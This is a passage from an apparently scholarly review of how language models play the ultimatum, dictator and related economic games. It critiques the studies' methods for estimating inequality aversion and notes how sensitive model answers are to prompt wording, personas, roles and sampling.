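That is a fair summary of what the models wrote, but a stated reason may not be what produced the offer, as the January version warns. The explanation also fits poorly with some of the models' answers as responders. If Llama 3.3 offers $9 because it expects an AI to reject less, it is odd that it would accept a few cents when it is the AI. The dictator game is a better test, because a model should give less as a dictator if the risk of rejection explains its generous offers.

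### Ten models with and without a veto

Polachek and colleagues made this comparison with ten models. For the ultimatum game, they reused the instructions that Andersen and colleagues had given to villagers in north-east India. They wrote a dictator version with as few changes as possible and added a fifth sum, 200,000 rupees, to the original four. They also told each model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees, and collected 150 replies for every combination of game, sum and wealth.

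According to the original instructions, a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer can keep the most by offering the minimum. This advice probably helps explain why the villagers offered only 19 per cent on average, about half the usual figure. The table covers the four sums that the villagers also faced.

| Player | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
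| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | 4% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 8% |
| Villagers | 19% | no experiment |

Two of the model names are doubtful because the paper's list of model identifiers gives Claude Opus 4.5 for the model the paper calls Opus 4.1, and GPT-5 for the one it calls GPT-5.1.

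Five models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1) offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators, as people do. Opus 4.1 offered a fifth of the money in the ultimatum game, where the other player could reject the offer, and gave almost nothing as dictator, as we would expect if the risk of rejection accounted for most of its offer.

The other five models gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game. GPT-4 gave away nearly half the money as a dictator, when it could have kept everything, but offered less than a quarter in the ultimatum game, where a rejected offer would have left it with nothing. Fear of rejection cannot explain this pattern, which Polachek and colleagues take as a sign that these models did not understand the difference between the games.

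This is plausible, but the instructions may also have contributed. Only the ultimatum instructions include an argument that the other player should accept any positive amount. A model that relied on this argument would not expect a low offer to be rejected, so it might offer as little in the ultimatum game as it gave in the dictator game. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4 and Kimi gave so much more as dictators, because the dictator instructions also say that the smallest gift leaves the proposer with the most money. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the games is small, and its direction depends on the sum. As a dictator, it gave 50 per cent of 200 rupees but only 20 per cent of 2,000, while in the ultimatum game it offered 40 per cent of both sums.

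The models' offers also changed less regularly than people's as the stakes rose. The villagers' average offer fell steadily from 24 per cent of the smallest sum to 12 per cent of 20,000 rupees. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell at every step, from 6 per cent to nothing. Kimi offered 5 per cent of 20 rupees, 0.5 per cent of 200, 19 per cent of 2,000 and 0.5 per cent of 20,000.

Collecting many replies does not make such patterns more informative about models in general. Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 40 per cent in all 300 ultimatum games with 200 rupees and in all 300 with 2,000. These results show that the model's answer to each prompt is stable, but they are little evidence of how it would answer a different one.

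Two changes to the prompt that should have made little difference had large effects on some models. Earlier earnings had not significantly changed the villagers' offers, but nine of the ten models offered less when told they already had 493 rupees. GPT-4's and Kimi's offers fell by about 15 percentage points. All the prompts began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated this instruction at the end, Kimi's offers rose by about 30 percentage points, while GPT-5.1's hardly changed. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) found more generally that a model's behaviour under one wording is often a poor guide to its behaviour under another with the same payoffs.

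DeepSeek-R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Polachek and colleagues print two examples for a sum of 20 rupees. Both mention that people often reject offers below 20 per cent and consider several amounts, including 1 rupee, before settling on 5. These offers are unusually generous, since the model's most common offer was 1 rupee, but the examples show that the model can discuss published human results before making an offer.

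### Matching people on average and in variety

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B) with the human players in Mei and colleagues' data. Each model had $100 to divide and gave 100 valid answers in each role.

As dictators, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen gave significantly more than people did. In the ultimatum game, only Qwen offered significantly more than people did. As responders, every model except DeepSeek would accept less than people would. GPT-4o gave $50 in all 100 dictator games and would accept $1 in all 100 of its replies as a responder.

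If a person behaved like GPT-4o, the Fehr-Schmidt model would imply that they strongly dislike being ahead and hardly mind being behind. Some people have such preferences, but a hundred people would not all give the same two answers. Wang and colleagues measured the standard deviation of answers across five tasks, as a fraction of the possible range. It was 0.23 for people and 0.22 for Llama, but 0.11 for Qwen, 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for DeepSeek.

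They also ran a kind of Turing test. For each comparison, they drew one answer from the model and one from the human data, and checked which was more likely to come from a human player. GPT-4o passed in every game, while Llama failed in two, even though its answers varied about as much as people's.

The test rewards common answers. If half is the most common human gift, a model that always gives half can't lose a comparison, whereas a model that matched the full range of human gifts would sometimes give an unusual amount and lose. Passing therefore shows that a model gives answers that people often give, not that it behaves like a group of people. The result also depends on the answer format. When Wang and colleagues replaced free answers with a list of options, 11 of the 20 averages changed significantly.

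### Punishing unfairness between other people

In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects a low offer is punishing unfairness to herself. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, studied a game in which a player can punish unfairness to someone else. One player divides 30 points with a second, who has to accept the division. A third player has 10 points of her own and can give up points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero, which leaves the second player's earnings unchanged.

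The divisions ranged from 15–15 to 20–10, and punishment cost between 0 and 9 points. Each of the 1,017 human participants faced all 60 combinations. The researchers then created 1,017 versions of each of four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). Each version had a persona based on one participant's age, sex and scores on psychological questionnaires.

People punished more often as the division became more unequal and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models rarely punished an equal split, but their punishment rate jumped at 16–14 and then stayed about the same up to 20–10. They also punished more often than people overall. The researchers estimate that when a person was as likely to punish as not, o3-mini would punish about 92 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 98 per cent.

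The cost of punishing generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more often when punishment was more expensive. The human participants also gave up little, since each point was worth 0.01 yuan and the most expensive punishment cost about one US cent.

The jump at 16–14 looks more like a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment than like inequality aversion. Suppose punishing a 16–14 split costs the third player 6 points. Before punishing, she has 10 points, which puts her 6 behind the divider and 4 behind the second player, or 10 behind in total. Afterwards, she has 4 points, the divider has none and the second player has 14. Her total shortfall is still 10 points, but she is now also 4 points ahead of the divider and has lost 6 points. A player with Fehr-Schmidt preferences would therefore never punish this split at that cost, but Liu and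 colleagues report that the models leaned towards punishment even when the inequality was small and the cost high. The experiment doesn't show how they would treat extreme unfairness, because the worst division still gave the second player a third of the points.

The prompts probably increased punishment as well. In the main experiment, people and models rated their emotions before deciding. When Liu and colleagues left out these ratings, both punished less often, and the difference was larger for three of the four models than for people. They conclude that the models use something like emotion to guide their decisions. The experiment is good evidence that asking a model to rate its feelings changes its later answers, but the change could also occur because a statement of anger makes punishment a more likely continuation of the text.

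### Models released in 2026

The models compared by Araujo and Uhlig, Polachek, Wang, Liu and their colleagues all came out before 2026, and most are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Models from the same family can differ greatly. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 per cent in one study, while the larger model that Polachek and colleagues call GPT-5.1 offered 45 per cent in another. The small DeepSeek-R1 offered 33 per cent and the full-sized one 4 per cent. The studies also used different prompts, so it is unclear from these comparisons how much of the difference comes from size.

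In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered between 40 and 50 per cent, at or a little above the human average, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. Many of the games lasted several rounds, so the comparison with people who play once is only approximate.

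Affonso's results for the prisoner's dilemma suggest that the behaviour of a developer's older models does not reliably predict that of its newer ones. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the cooperation rate fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano. Over several generations of Google's Gemini Flash models, it rose from 8 to 57 per cent. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, so the fall did not extend to all of OpenAI's newer models.

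Models that cooperate equally often may also do so for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth and last, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round. Gemini's drop resembles the difference between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, because the recipient in a dictator game can't respond either.

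Newer models are also far from accurate when they predict what people will do. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models used in behavioural science, includes a task in which a model predicts a person's choice in one game from choices in other games. Claude Opus 5's predictions were off by an average of 21.2 points for dictators, 12.3 for ultimatum proposers and 15.6 for responders. The older GPT-4.1 did slightly worse for dictators (22.6) and proposers (15.4), and slightly better for responders (15.4). A model that predicts human choices well could still make quite different offers of its own.

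## Estimating inequality aversion in a language model

A model's average offer does not show whether it is averse to inequality, or how strongly. To estimate this, researchers have to fit a utility function to the model's answers, as economists do for people. Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function to the answers of nine language models and concluded that all but one were notably more averse to inequality than people usually are in similar experiments. Most of these models did offer about half in at least some versions of the dictator game, but the strength of the aversion that Cook and colleagues report depends on assumptions that their game can't test.

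### Offers from ten open models

Cook and colleagues chose ten models that anyone can download, so that other researchers could repeat the work. Eight have between 7 and 27 billion parameters. The other two, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, have about 109 billion and 400 billion. Each model answered about 120 dictator prompts with a number *p* between 0 and 1, the share of the pot it would offer. The prompts varied the size of the pot, whether the model had to give a reason, and the model's role (participant, "Player A" in a story, or adviser to Player A).

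The size of the pot made no meaningful difference to the offers, but the role often changed them. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1 per cent as an adviser, 16 per cent as a participant and 44 per cent as Player A. Scout offered 1 per cent as an adviser and about 45 per cent in the other two roles. OLMo 2 offered about half and Gemma 3 offered nothing, regardless of role.

The low offers from advisers may reflect the adviser prompt's reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible. That reminder can't explain why Mistral Small 3.1 offered so much more as Player A than as a participant, since neither of those prompts states a goal.

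As a check, Cook and colleagues gave eight of the models the pie game, in which even a selfish player should offer half. Nearly all the offers were close to half. We would expect this from models that understood the rules, but a model that answered "half" to any question about sharing would also pass.

### Disguising the game and steering the model

Cook and colleagues then disguised the dictator game. In one version, a traveller back from Japan can sell leftover yen to an acquaintance at a discount of *p*, or exchange them at the full rate if the acquaintance declines. In another, a currency trader can offer a discount to an institutional buyer. As in the original game, a *p* of zero always earns the most.

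Offers generally fell. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. OLMo 2 offered the acquaintance a discount of about 39 per cent when asked only for a number, and 17 per cent when also asked for a reason. But Phi 4 still recommended 53 per cent, almost exactly what it had recommended as an adviser in the undisguised game.

Cook and colleagues suggest two explanations. The disguises imply more social distance, which makes people less generous, and they seem to stop models from recalling the academic literature on these games. Social distance does not explain the yen results well, because replacing the acquaintance with a best friend changed the average discount by no more than about two percentage points. The disguises also change who owns the money. In the original prompt, two players must divide a pot, whereas in the yen version the traveller already owns the money. People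 give less of what they have earned, so a fair-minded player could make different offers in the two versions.

They also changed the models' internal activity directly. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". They recorded the model's internal activity for each prompt, as a set of numbers, and subtracted one set from the other. The result, called a control vector, is a direction in that activity that roughly corresponds to the difference between self-interest and fairness. They then multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the model's internal activity while the model played the game.

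Adding the vector in the self-interested direction moved offers towards zero, and adding it in the opposite direction moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 could be pushed towards an equal split, though only at extreme strengths. Cook and colleagues had built the vector from the currency-trading version of the game, yet it considerably changed offers in the ordinary dictator game, so its effect was not limited to the original wording. But this does not show that the model normally weighs its own payoff against inequality, because the vector may work much like an instruction to be selfish or fair.

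Personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues described 60 fictional people in the prompts and collected about 25,000 replies from each of seven models. Differences between the personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 per cent of the variation in every other model's.

### The fitted weights

To estimate inequality aversion, Cook and colleagues assumed that the other player would accept any offer and used this utility function, in which the whole pot is worth 1:

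*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − β max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − α max(2*p* − 1, 0)

The letters here follow Fehr and Schmidt. Cook and colleagues swap them, so the weight they call α applies when the dictator is ahead.

The function alone predicts the same offer every time. To allow for variation, Cook and colleagues added a random amount to the utility of each possible offer, which gives the probability

Pr(*p*) = exp(*v*(*p*)/λ) / Σ*_q_* exp(*v*(*q*)/λ)

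where *q* runs over all the possible offers, in steps of a tenth of the pot. This has the same form as the formula for choosing tokens, with λ in place of the temperature, so a larger λ makes the offers more random. They then looked for the values of α, β and λ that made the observed offers most likely.

The paper reports the estimates as natural logarithms, and the table shows them converted back. Gemma 3 is missing because its offers never varied. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the value of β that would fit the same offers equally well if α were zero.

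| Model | β (ahead) | α (behind) | λ (noise) | β if α is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
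| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

For comparison, Cook and colleagues quote human values of −0.86 and −0.71 in logarithms, or about 0.42 and 0.49. They cite an early version of Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), which found average human weights of 0.426 on being behind and 0.290 on being ahead. Their first figure, 0.42, matches the human weight on being behind, but they compare it with the models' weight on being ahead. Their second figure, 0.49, matches neither average.

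The corrected human weight on being ahead is 0.29 rather than 0.42, which makes the gap between models and people even wider, so the correction does not weaken their claim. The gap is still wide using the average of 0.331 from the later version of the meta-analysis.

More seriously, the estimates are implausibly high. Eight of the nine models have a β above 1, whereas Nunnari and Pozzi found no value that high among 144 human estimates. If a player with a β above 1 had $10 and the other player had nothing, she would rather destroy the money than keep it. With OLMo 2's β of 3.68, keeping it would give her a utility of about −27.

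No model faced such a choice. In the dictator game, a β of 0.6 predicts the same best offer as one of 3.68.

### Why the size of the weights is uncertain

If half is the best offer for any β above 0.5, the estimates above 1 must come from how the offers varied. Suppose a model offers half nine times as often as it offers 40 per cent. Under the formula, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(0.1(2β − 1)/λ), which equals nine when 2β − 1 is about 22 times λ. That gives a β of 0.72 if λ is 0.02, 1.6 if λ is 0.1, and 3.8 if λ is 0.3.

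Even with offers above half, the data cannot separately identify α, β and λ. The rate at which the probability falls as the model gives away more than half depends on (1 + 2α)/λ, and the offers below half depend on (2β − 1)/λ. The data therefore determine only these two ratios, so for any choice of λ, some pair of weights α and β fits the offers exactly as well as the published estimates do.

This follows from the published equations, though Cook and colleagues do not discuss it. Unless their procedure included a restriction they do not describe, it must have returned one of many equally good answers. The last column of the table shows how much the choice of answer matters. If α is zero, well within the range of human estimates, β falls below 1 for every model except OLMo 2. If α can be negative, as it is for many people, β could be anything above 0.5 for all eight models with high estimates.

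Most of the published standard errors are small, but other estimates might still fit the data equally well. Cook and colleagues calculated the standard errors by bootstrapping, which means refitting the function to repeated random samples of the data. If each search starts from the same values, it may stop at nearly the same answer every time, even when many others fit equally well. Scout's standard error is large in any case, with one standard error either side of its estimate giving a β between about 1.1 and 6.2.

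Only the ratio of λ to the weights affects the predictions here, so Cook and colleagues can't conclude from a small λ that the Fehr-Schmidt function explains the offers well. Taken at face value, the estimates also imply quite noisy offers. Phi 4's values imply that it offers exactly half only about 42 per cent of the time.

The estimate of β also depends on how consistent the model's answers are. If a model offered half in every run, β would have no finite estimate, because a higher β (or a lower λ) would always make those answers slightly more likely. Researchers can alter this consistency by changing the temperature. If the offer depends on a single token, halving the temperature doubles both of the ratios that the data determine. An analyst who kept λ fixed would then estimate a much higher β, although the model had not changed.

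Human choices vary too, but experimenters have no such setting to adjust. They also pay people, which gives β a clear unit. A person with a β of 0.4 values closing a $1 lead as much as 40 cents of her own money. A language model's dollars are only numbers in the prompt. If the model made the two numbers equal regardless of its assigned payoff, the fitted β would again have no upper limit, even though the model had given up nothing of value.

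The estimates may not even apply to the same model in another role. The values for Mistral Small 3.1 imply an average offer of about 43 per cent. That is close to what it offered as Player A, but as a participant it offered 16 per cent, or 22 per cent when asked for a reason. Offers spread evenly between nothing and half would average 25 per cent. Both participant averages are below that, so low offers were more common, and the same equation would give the model a β below 0.5 as a participant, whatever the value of λ.

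Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the Fehr-Schmidt function is flexible enough to "rationalize essentially any observed behavior". They contrast it with a job-search task in which they estimated how patient the models were. A model could make choices in that task that no degree of patience would explain, such as accepting a permanent wage below its unemployment benefit. Every model sometimes failed to fit the theory, and the smallest, Mistral v0.3, hardly ever fitted it. The dictator game has no comparable test, because some combination of Fehr-Schmidt weights and noise will account for any share a model offers, from nothing to everything.

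### A dictator game with a right to refuse

The equation also leaves out the other player's decision. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, the dictator keeps the whole pot if the other player refuses, but the prompt closely resembles an ultimatum game, and some models gave reasons that fit an ultimatum game instead.

Phi 4's explanation for offering 40 per cent was that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 offered nothing or almost nothing, but its stated reason was "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". One Mistral model, playing an accountant called Kathleen, correctly stated that it would keep everything if the recipient refused, then offered 45 per cent, partly to give both players an incentive to accept.

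If a model offers 40 per cent to avoid rejection, the estimate of its dislike of being ahead will be too high, because the fitted function has no term for the chance of acceptance. The models' stated reasons may not be what produced the offers, so it is unclear how much this raised the estimates. But the two motives could plausibly have been confused, given that Polachek and colleagues found that only five of ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators. A standard dictator game, in which the recipient cannot reject the offer, would have avoided the problem.

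### Changing the value of a gift

Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 tended to give away half its money in the dictator game, and they interpreted this as fairness. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, improved on this experiment by multiplying each donation by a factor before the recipient received it. Varying the factor let them compare three explanations for an even split: inequality aversion, altruism and the attraction of half as a focal point.

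Researchers can separate these motives in people in the same way, as the example in the table shows. Four imaginary players each have ten tokens, worth $1 each if kept, and all four give away five when a token is also worth $1 to the recipient. The altruists follow Andreoni and Miller's function with equal weights on the two payoffs. The first altruist has an *r* of 0.5, so she cares more about the total than the second, whose *r* is almost zero. In the last column, a token is again worth $1 to the recipient, but the recipient starts with $4.

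| Player | Worth $1 | Worth $2 | Worth $3 | Worth $1, recipient starts with $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse (β = 0.6) | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Altruist (*r* = 0.5) | 5 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Altruist (*r* near 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Always gives half | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

As gifts become more valuable, the inequality-averse player gives fewer tokens and the first altruist gives more, while the player who always gives half continues to do so.

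Dodivers and Rafai concluded that GPT-3.5's donations reflected a focal point rather than fairness. For GPT-4o, altruism explained the donations better than inequality aversion did. So two models can both look fair at the ordinary price of giving and respond quite differently when it changes. Neither model behaved as the Fehr-Schmidt account predicts. Both are old OpenAI models, so the result may not hold for others.

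The third row of the table shows that changing the multiplier does not separate every motive. An altruist with an *r* close to zero always gives away the same fraction of her tokens, so she looks exactly like someone who always gives half. Giving the recipient some money at the start would tell them apart. The altruist would then give three tokens, leaving both players with $7, while someone who always gives half would still give five.

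### An estimate from the ultimatum game

Using the ultimatum game creates different problems. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Gemma-7B, a small Google model, play the game with sums from 2 to 10 and offers in whole numbers. They ran each version 100 times and reported an α of about 0.454 and a β of about 0.542. They concluded that the model was less inclined than people to reject unfair offers, more averse to being ahead, and more averse to inequality overall.

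Corazzini and colleagues based α on the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time. This was close to 1, the smallest positive offer possible, and they take this to mean that the model accepts any positive offer. A responder with an α of zero would do the same, but one with an α of 0.454 would reject anything below about 24 per cent of the sum, including an offer of 1 or 2 out of 10.

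The main text does not give the formula behind the estimate, but a general problem arises when a responder accepts even the smallest offer. Researchers then have only an upper limit for α, because they have not found the point at which she switches from rejecting to accepting. Accepting 1 out of 10 means that α is at most 0.125, while accepting 1 out of 3 means only that it is at most 1. Treating the smallest offer as the switching point therefore gives a different α for each sum, even if the responder accepts every offer.

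The estimate of β is based on the average offer. But a proposer in the ultimatum game whose β is zero may still offer half because she expects a lower offer to be rejected. Gemma-7B accepts low offers as a responder, but it may still expect others to reject them when it is the proposer.

The average may also reflect a rule of offering about half. When Corazzini and colleagues gave the players male or female names, average offers were between 46 and 48 per cent. A player who always offered half, rounded down to a whole number, would offer 45.6 per cent on average across these nine sums, and might have no particular feeling about being ahead.

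The model's estimated β is larger than its α. This would not be unusual even if the estimates were accurate, because Nunnari and Pozzi found α to be the larger weight in only a minority of human cases. Their finding conflicts with Corazzini and colleagues' view that a β larger than α reverses the human pattern.

### Choices that would identify both weights

Estimates of inequality aversion in people mostly come from tasks richer than dividing a pot once. Of the tasks that Nunnari and Pozzi list for estimating β, 56 per cent are short menus in which people choose between equality and a larger total, and only 6 per cent are standard dictator games. Researchers can give the same menus to language models. *General Social Agents* (2025), for example, uses six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games, each with two possible allocations. It compares human choices with those of ordinary AI agents and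 of agents given particular levels of self-interest, inequity aversion and concern for efficiency. It also includes agents given irrelevant tastes, such as for taxidermy or swimming, which helps show whether the economic motives matter or whether any added description would change the answers.

As in the human tests, a menu for estimating both weights should put the model ahead in some choices and behind in others, and give the other player no say. It should also include choices that destroy money, or the researcher can't tell whether β is above 1. The table gives examples, with the chooser's payoff first.

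| First option | Second option | The chooser prefers the second if |
|---|---|---|
| $10–$10 | $9–$9 | never |
| $10–$0 | $6–$6 | β is above 0.4 |
| $10–$4 | $8–$5 | β is above 0.67 |
| $10–$0 | $0–$0 | β is above 1 |
| $6–$10 | $5–$5 | α is above 0.25 |
| $3–$9 | $2–$4 | α is above 0.25 |

The first pair tests whether the model responds to the payoffs at all. Each option gives both players the same amount, so α and β make no difference, and a model that often chose $9 each would be answering partly at random. The frequency of that choice would give an estimate of λ that did not depend on α or β.

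Researchers would then repeat the other pairs with slightly different amounts to find where the model's choice changes. If the model chooses $10–$0 and $7 each equally often, its β is 0.3, because 10 − 10 × 0.3 = 7. This calculation doesn't require λ, since noise favours neither option when their utilities are equal. The method also works if the model always gives the same answer to a given pair. If it chooses $10–$0 over $7 each but $8 each over $10–$0, its β must be between 0.2 and 0.3.

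The last two pairs both test whether α is above 0.25, but only the first contains an equal split. A model with an α above 0.25 should choose $5–$5 in the first pair and $2–$4 in the second. If a model chooses $5–$5 but then chooses $3–$9, no single α fits both answers, and it may have picked the equal split only because equal splits stand out.

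## How wording, role and sampling change the result

Even a well-designed menu of choices would produce an estimate for only one set of instructions. A language model's prompt specifies the player's identity, the situation and the money, so rewording it can change all three, whereas rewording the instructions for human players does not change who they are or how much they can earn.

### System prompts and small rewordings

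Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave the dictator game to eight models from eight developers. They wrote ten versions of the instructions, which differed only in neutral wording, and collected ten answers to each. They then changed one feature at a time (the system prompt, the amount or the unit), testing eight versions of each. Four of the system prompts were empty or very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The other four were the longer prompts of the commercial chatbots DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

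Most models usually split the money evenly. The short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. But DeepSeek's prompt made Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 markedly more generous, and Grok's prompt did the same for the first three. Claude's prompt had no significant effect. The size of the shifts is uncertain, because Einwiller and colleagues plot the offers without giving averages. They also list Llama elsewhere among the models that hardly responded to system prompts, which is inconsistent with this result.

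People usually talk to a model through a product with a long system prompt, whereas researchers often use a short one or none. GPT-4.1 mini might therefore split money evenly in an experiment but give away more in a chatbot. An experiment that used a long prompt would not show which of its many instructions changed the offers.

Rewording the request affected some models much more than others. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to an even split across the ten wordings and all the amounts and units. Gemini's offers varied widely, and it was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. That difference is better evidence that wording matters than differences between dollars, litres of water and kilograms of rice, since a sensible player might divide water differently from cash.

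One weakness is that each model also converted its own free-text answers into numbers, so a model that sometimes misread its answers would look like an erratic player. Another is that all eight models are now old. But the problem is not limited to this game. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, cites evidence that trivial changes, such as new labels for the answer options, can change models' answers more than 70 per cent of the time.

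### Personas

Researchers often use personas to get variety from a model that would otherwise repeat itself. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2026) tested whether this variety resembles the differences between people. Ma used models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3) and included GPT-4o for comparison. For each dictator game, Ma drew a new persona with one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and nine demographic details, including age, income and occupation. The recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards. In some games the dictator could take money as well as give it.

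Ma then estimated how each detail changed the gift and compared the direction of the effect with human experiments. Llama 3.1 405B matched people on 10 of 14 factors, and GPT-4o on only two. Richer personas gave more when a Llama or Gemma model played them, but less when a Phi or Qwen model did. Results also differed within the same family, with female personas giving more in the largest and smallest Llama models but not in the 70B one. Ma found no clear pattern for predicting a model's response to a persona from the model's family or size.

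Changing the situation had more consistent effects than changing the persona. Eight of ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards. Most gave less when they could also take money, as people did in List's dictator games.

GPT-4o may have scored low because the persona had little influence on its answers. A factor counted as a match only if its effect was significant, and none of the personality dimensions had a significant effect in GPT-4o, so the low score doesn't show that it reversed the human pattern. It also would not be surprising for one of ten models to score ten out of 14 by chance. If all 14 effects were significant but their directions were random, a model would match people on seven factors on average and on at least ten about 9 per cent of the time.

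Ma also left out games in which the model miscalculated the final payoffs. This was a sensible check, but it removed less than 4 per cent of the games for Llama 3.1 70B and almost 95 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. The remaining games may be unrepresentative, because the arithmetic is easier when the model gives nothing than when it gives $17.

A strong persona effect can also be misleading if the prompt describes the behaviour being measured. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which runs classic psychology experiments on models, acknowledges that its personality descriptions overlap in wording with several of the behaviours it measures. If a prompt describes the dictator as kind and generous and the model then gives half, the result mostly shows that the model follows instructions.

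### Playing, advising and predicting

The researcher also has to decide whose choice the model is making. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, Llama 3.3 offered another AI far more when it played for itself than when it advised a human. Cook and colleagues also found large differences between the roles of participant, named player and adviser.

An offer means something different in each of these roles. Addressing the model as a participant is closest to the human instructions, but it is unclear who would receive the money the model keeps. If the model plays a named character, its offer may show what it treats as a plausible next event in a story. An adviser has a client with easily understood interests, so this role is the most relevant to a firm that wants a model to bargain for it. But a low offer may reflect loyalty to the client, so it can't show that the model itself puts little weight on equality.

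In a second set of games, Ma asked the models to predict what a person with a given background would choose, instead of playing as that person. GPT-4o matched the human pattern on four factors, up from two when it played the person, and Llama 3.1 405B matched it on ten both times. Researchers can check such predictions against human data, though the model's own offers may still be quite different.

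### Stakes that nobody pays

Researchers don't pay the models, but Wang and colleagues tested whether a promise of payment in the prompt still affects the answers. They scored models on how consistently their choices fitted some utility function, with 1 as a perfect score. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered GPT's score by only 0.004 in choices about risk. Qwen's choices, however, became substantially less consistent as the stakes increased by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000.

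The size of the payoffs can change a model's choices even when nobody receives them. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), multiplying the payoffs by a constant changed Grok's cooperation rate by as much as 64 percentage points. The five models often moved in opposite directions, and much of the change occurred at scales too small for a human player to notice a meaningful difference. Higher stakes usually have modest effects on people, so the models were not just reproducing the human response, though they might have learned a distorted version of it.

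Some researchers attach stakes to the numbers that might matter more to a model. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), models choose between a gamble and a guaranteed number of tokens. Some prompts state that the final number of tokens will determine how many extra GPU cores (computing hardware) the recipient gets, or how strongly its later answers are steered towards helpful behaviour. Others state that a human will receive $10 per token. Only the human version gives an exchange rate, so a difference between the versions could come from the recipient or from the more precise stakes. Unless somebody actually allocates the GPU cores, the model is responding only to a description of them.

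*Artificial Effort* (2026) separates two possible effects of promised pay by varying whether prompts offer money for correct answers and whether they ask the model to simulate a human. If the offer changed a model's answers only when it was simulating a human, the model would probably be portraying how a paid person behaves.

If a researcher paid a real recipient whatever the model gave, the gift would be real, but the model would still lose nothing. The researcher could instead use the game's payoffs as rewards in further training, but the model's later choices would then reflect that training and could not be used to measure its earlier behavior.

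### One hundred answers are not one hundred people

The model in the earlier example offers $5 out of $10 in 70 per cent of runs, $4 in 20 per cent and nothing in 10 per cent, for an average of $4.30. The standard deviation of the offers is about $1.50, so with 100 replies the standard error of the average is $1.50/√100, or 15 cents. With 10,000 replies it would be 1.5 cents. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) likens a language model to a machine that makes a new die for each prompt and then rolls it. More rolls give a more precise average for one wording, but they don't show what the model would offer under another.

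When a hundred people play a game, each answer comes from a different person, so researchers can use the differences between answers to estimate what others would do. A hundred replies from one model are more like one person's answers on a hundred occasions, with her memory erased each time. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls it pseudoreplication to analyse such replies as if they came from independent participants. GPT-4o gave exactly half in all 100 of Wang and colleagues' dictator games, so its standard error by the usual formula is zero. That figure applies to one prompt and doesn't show what the model would do with another.

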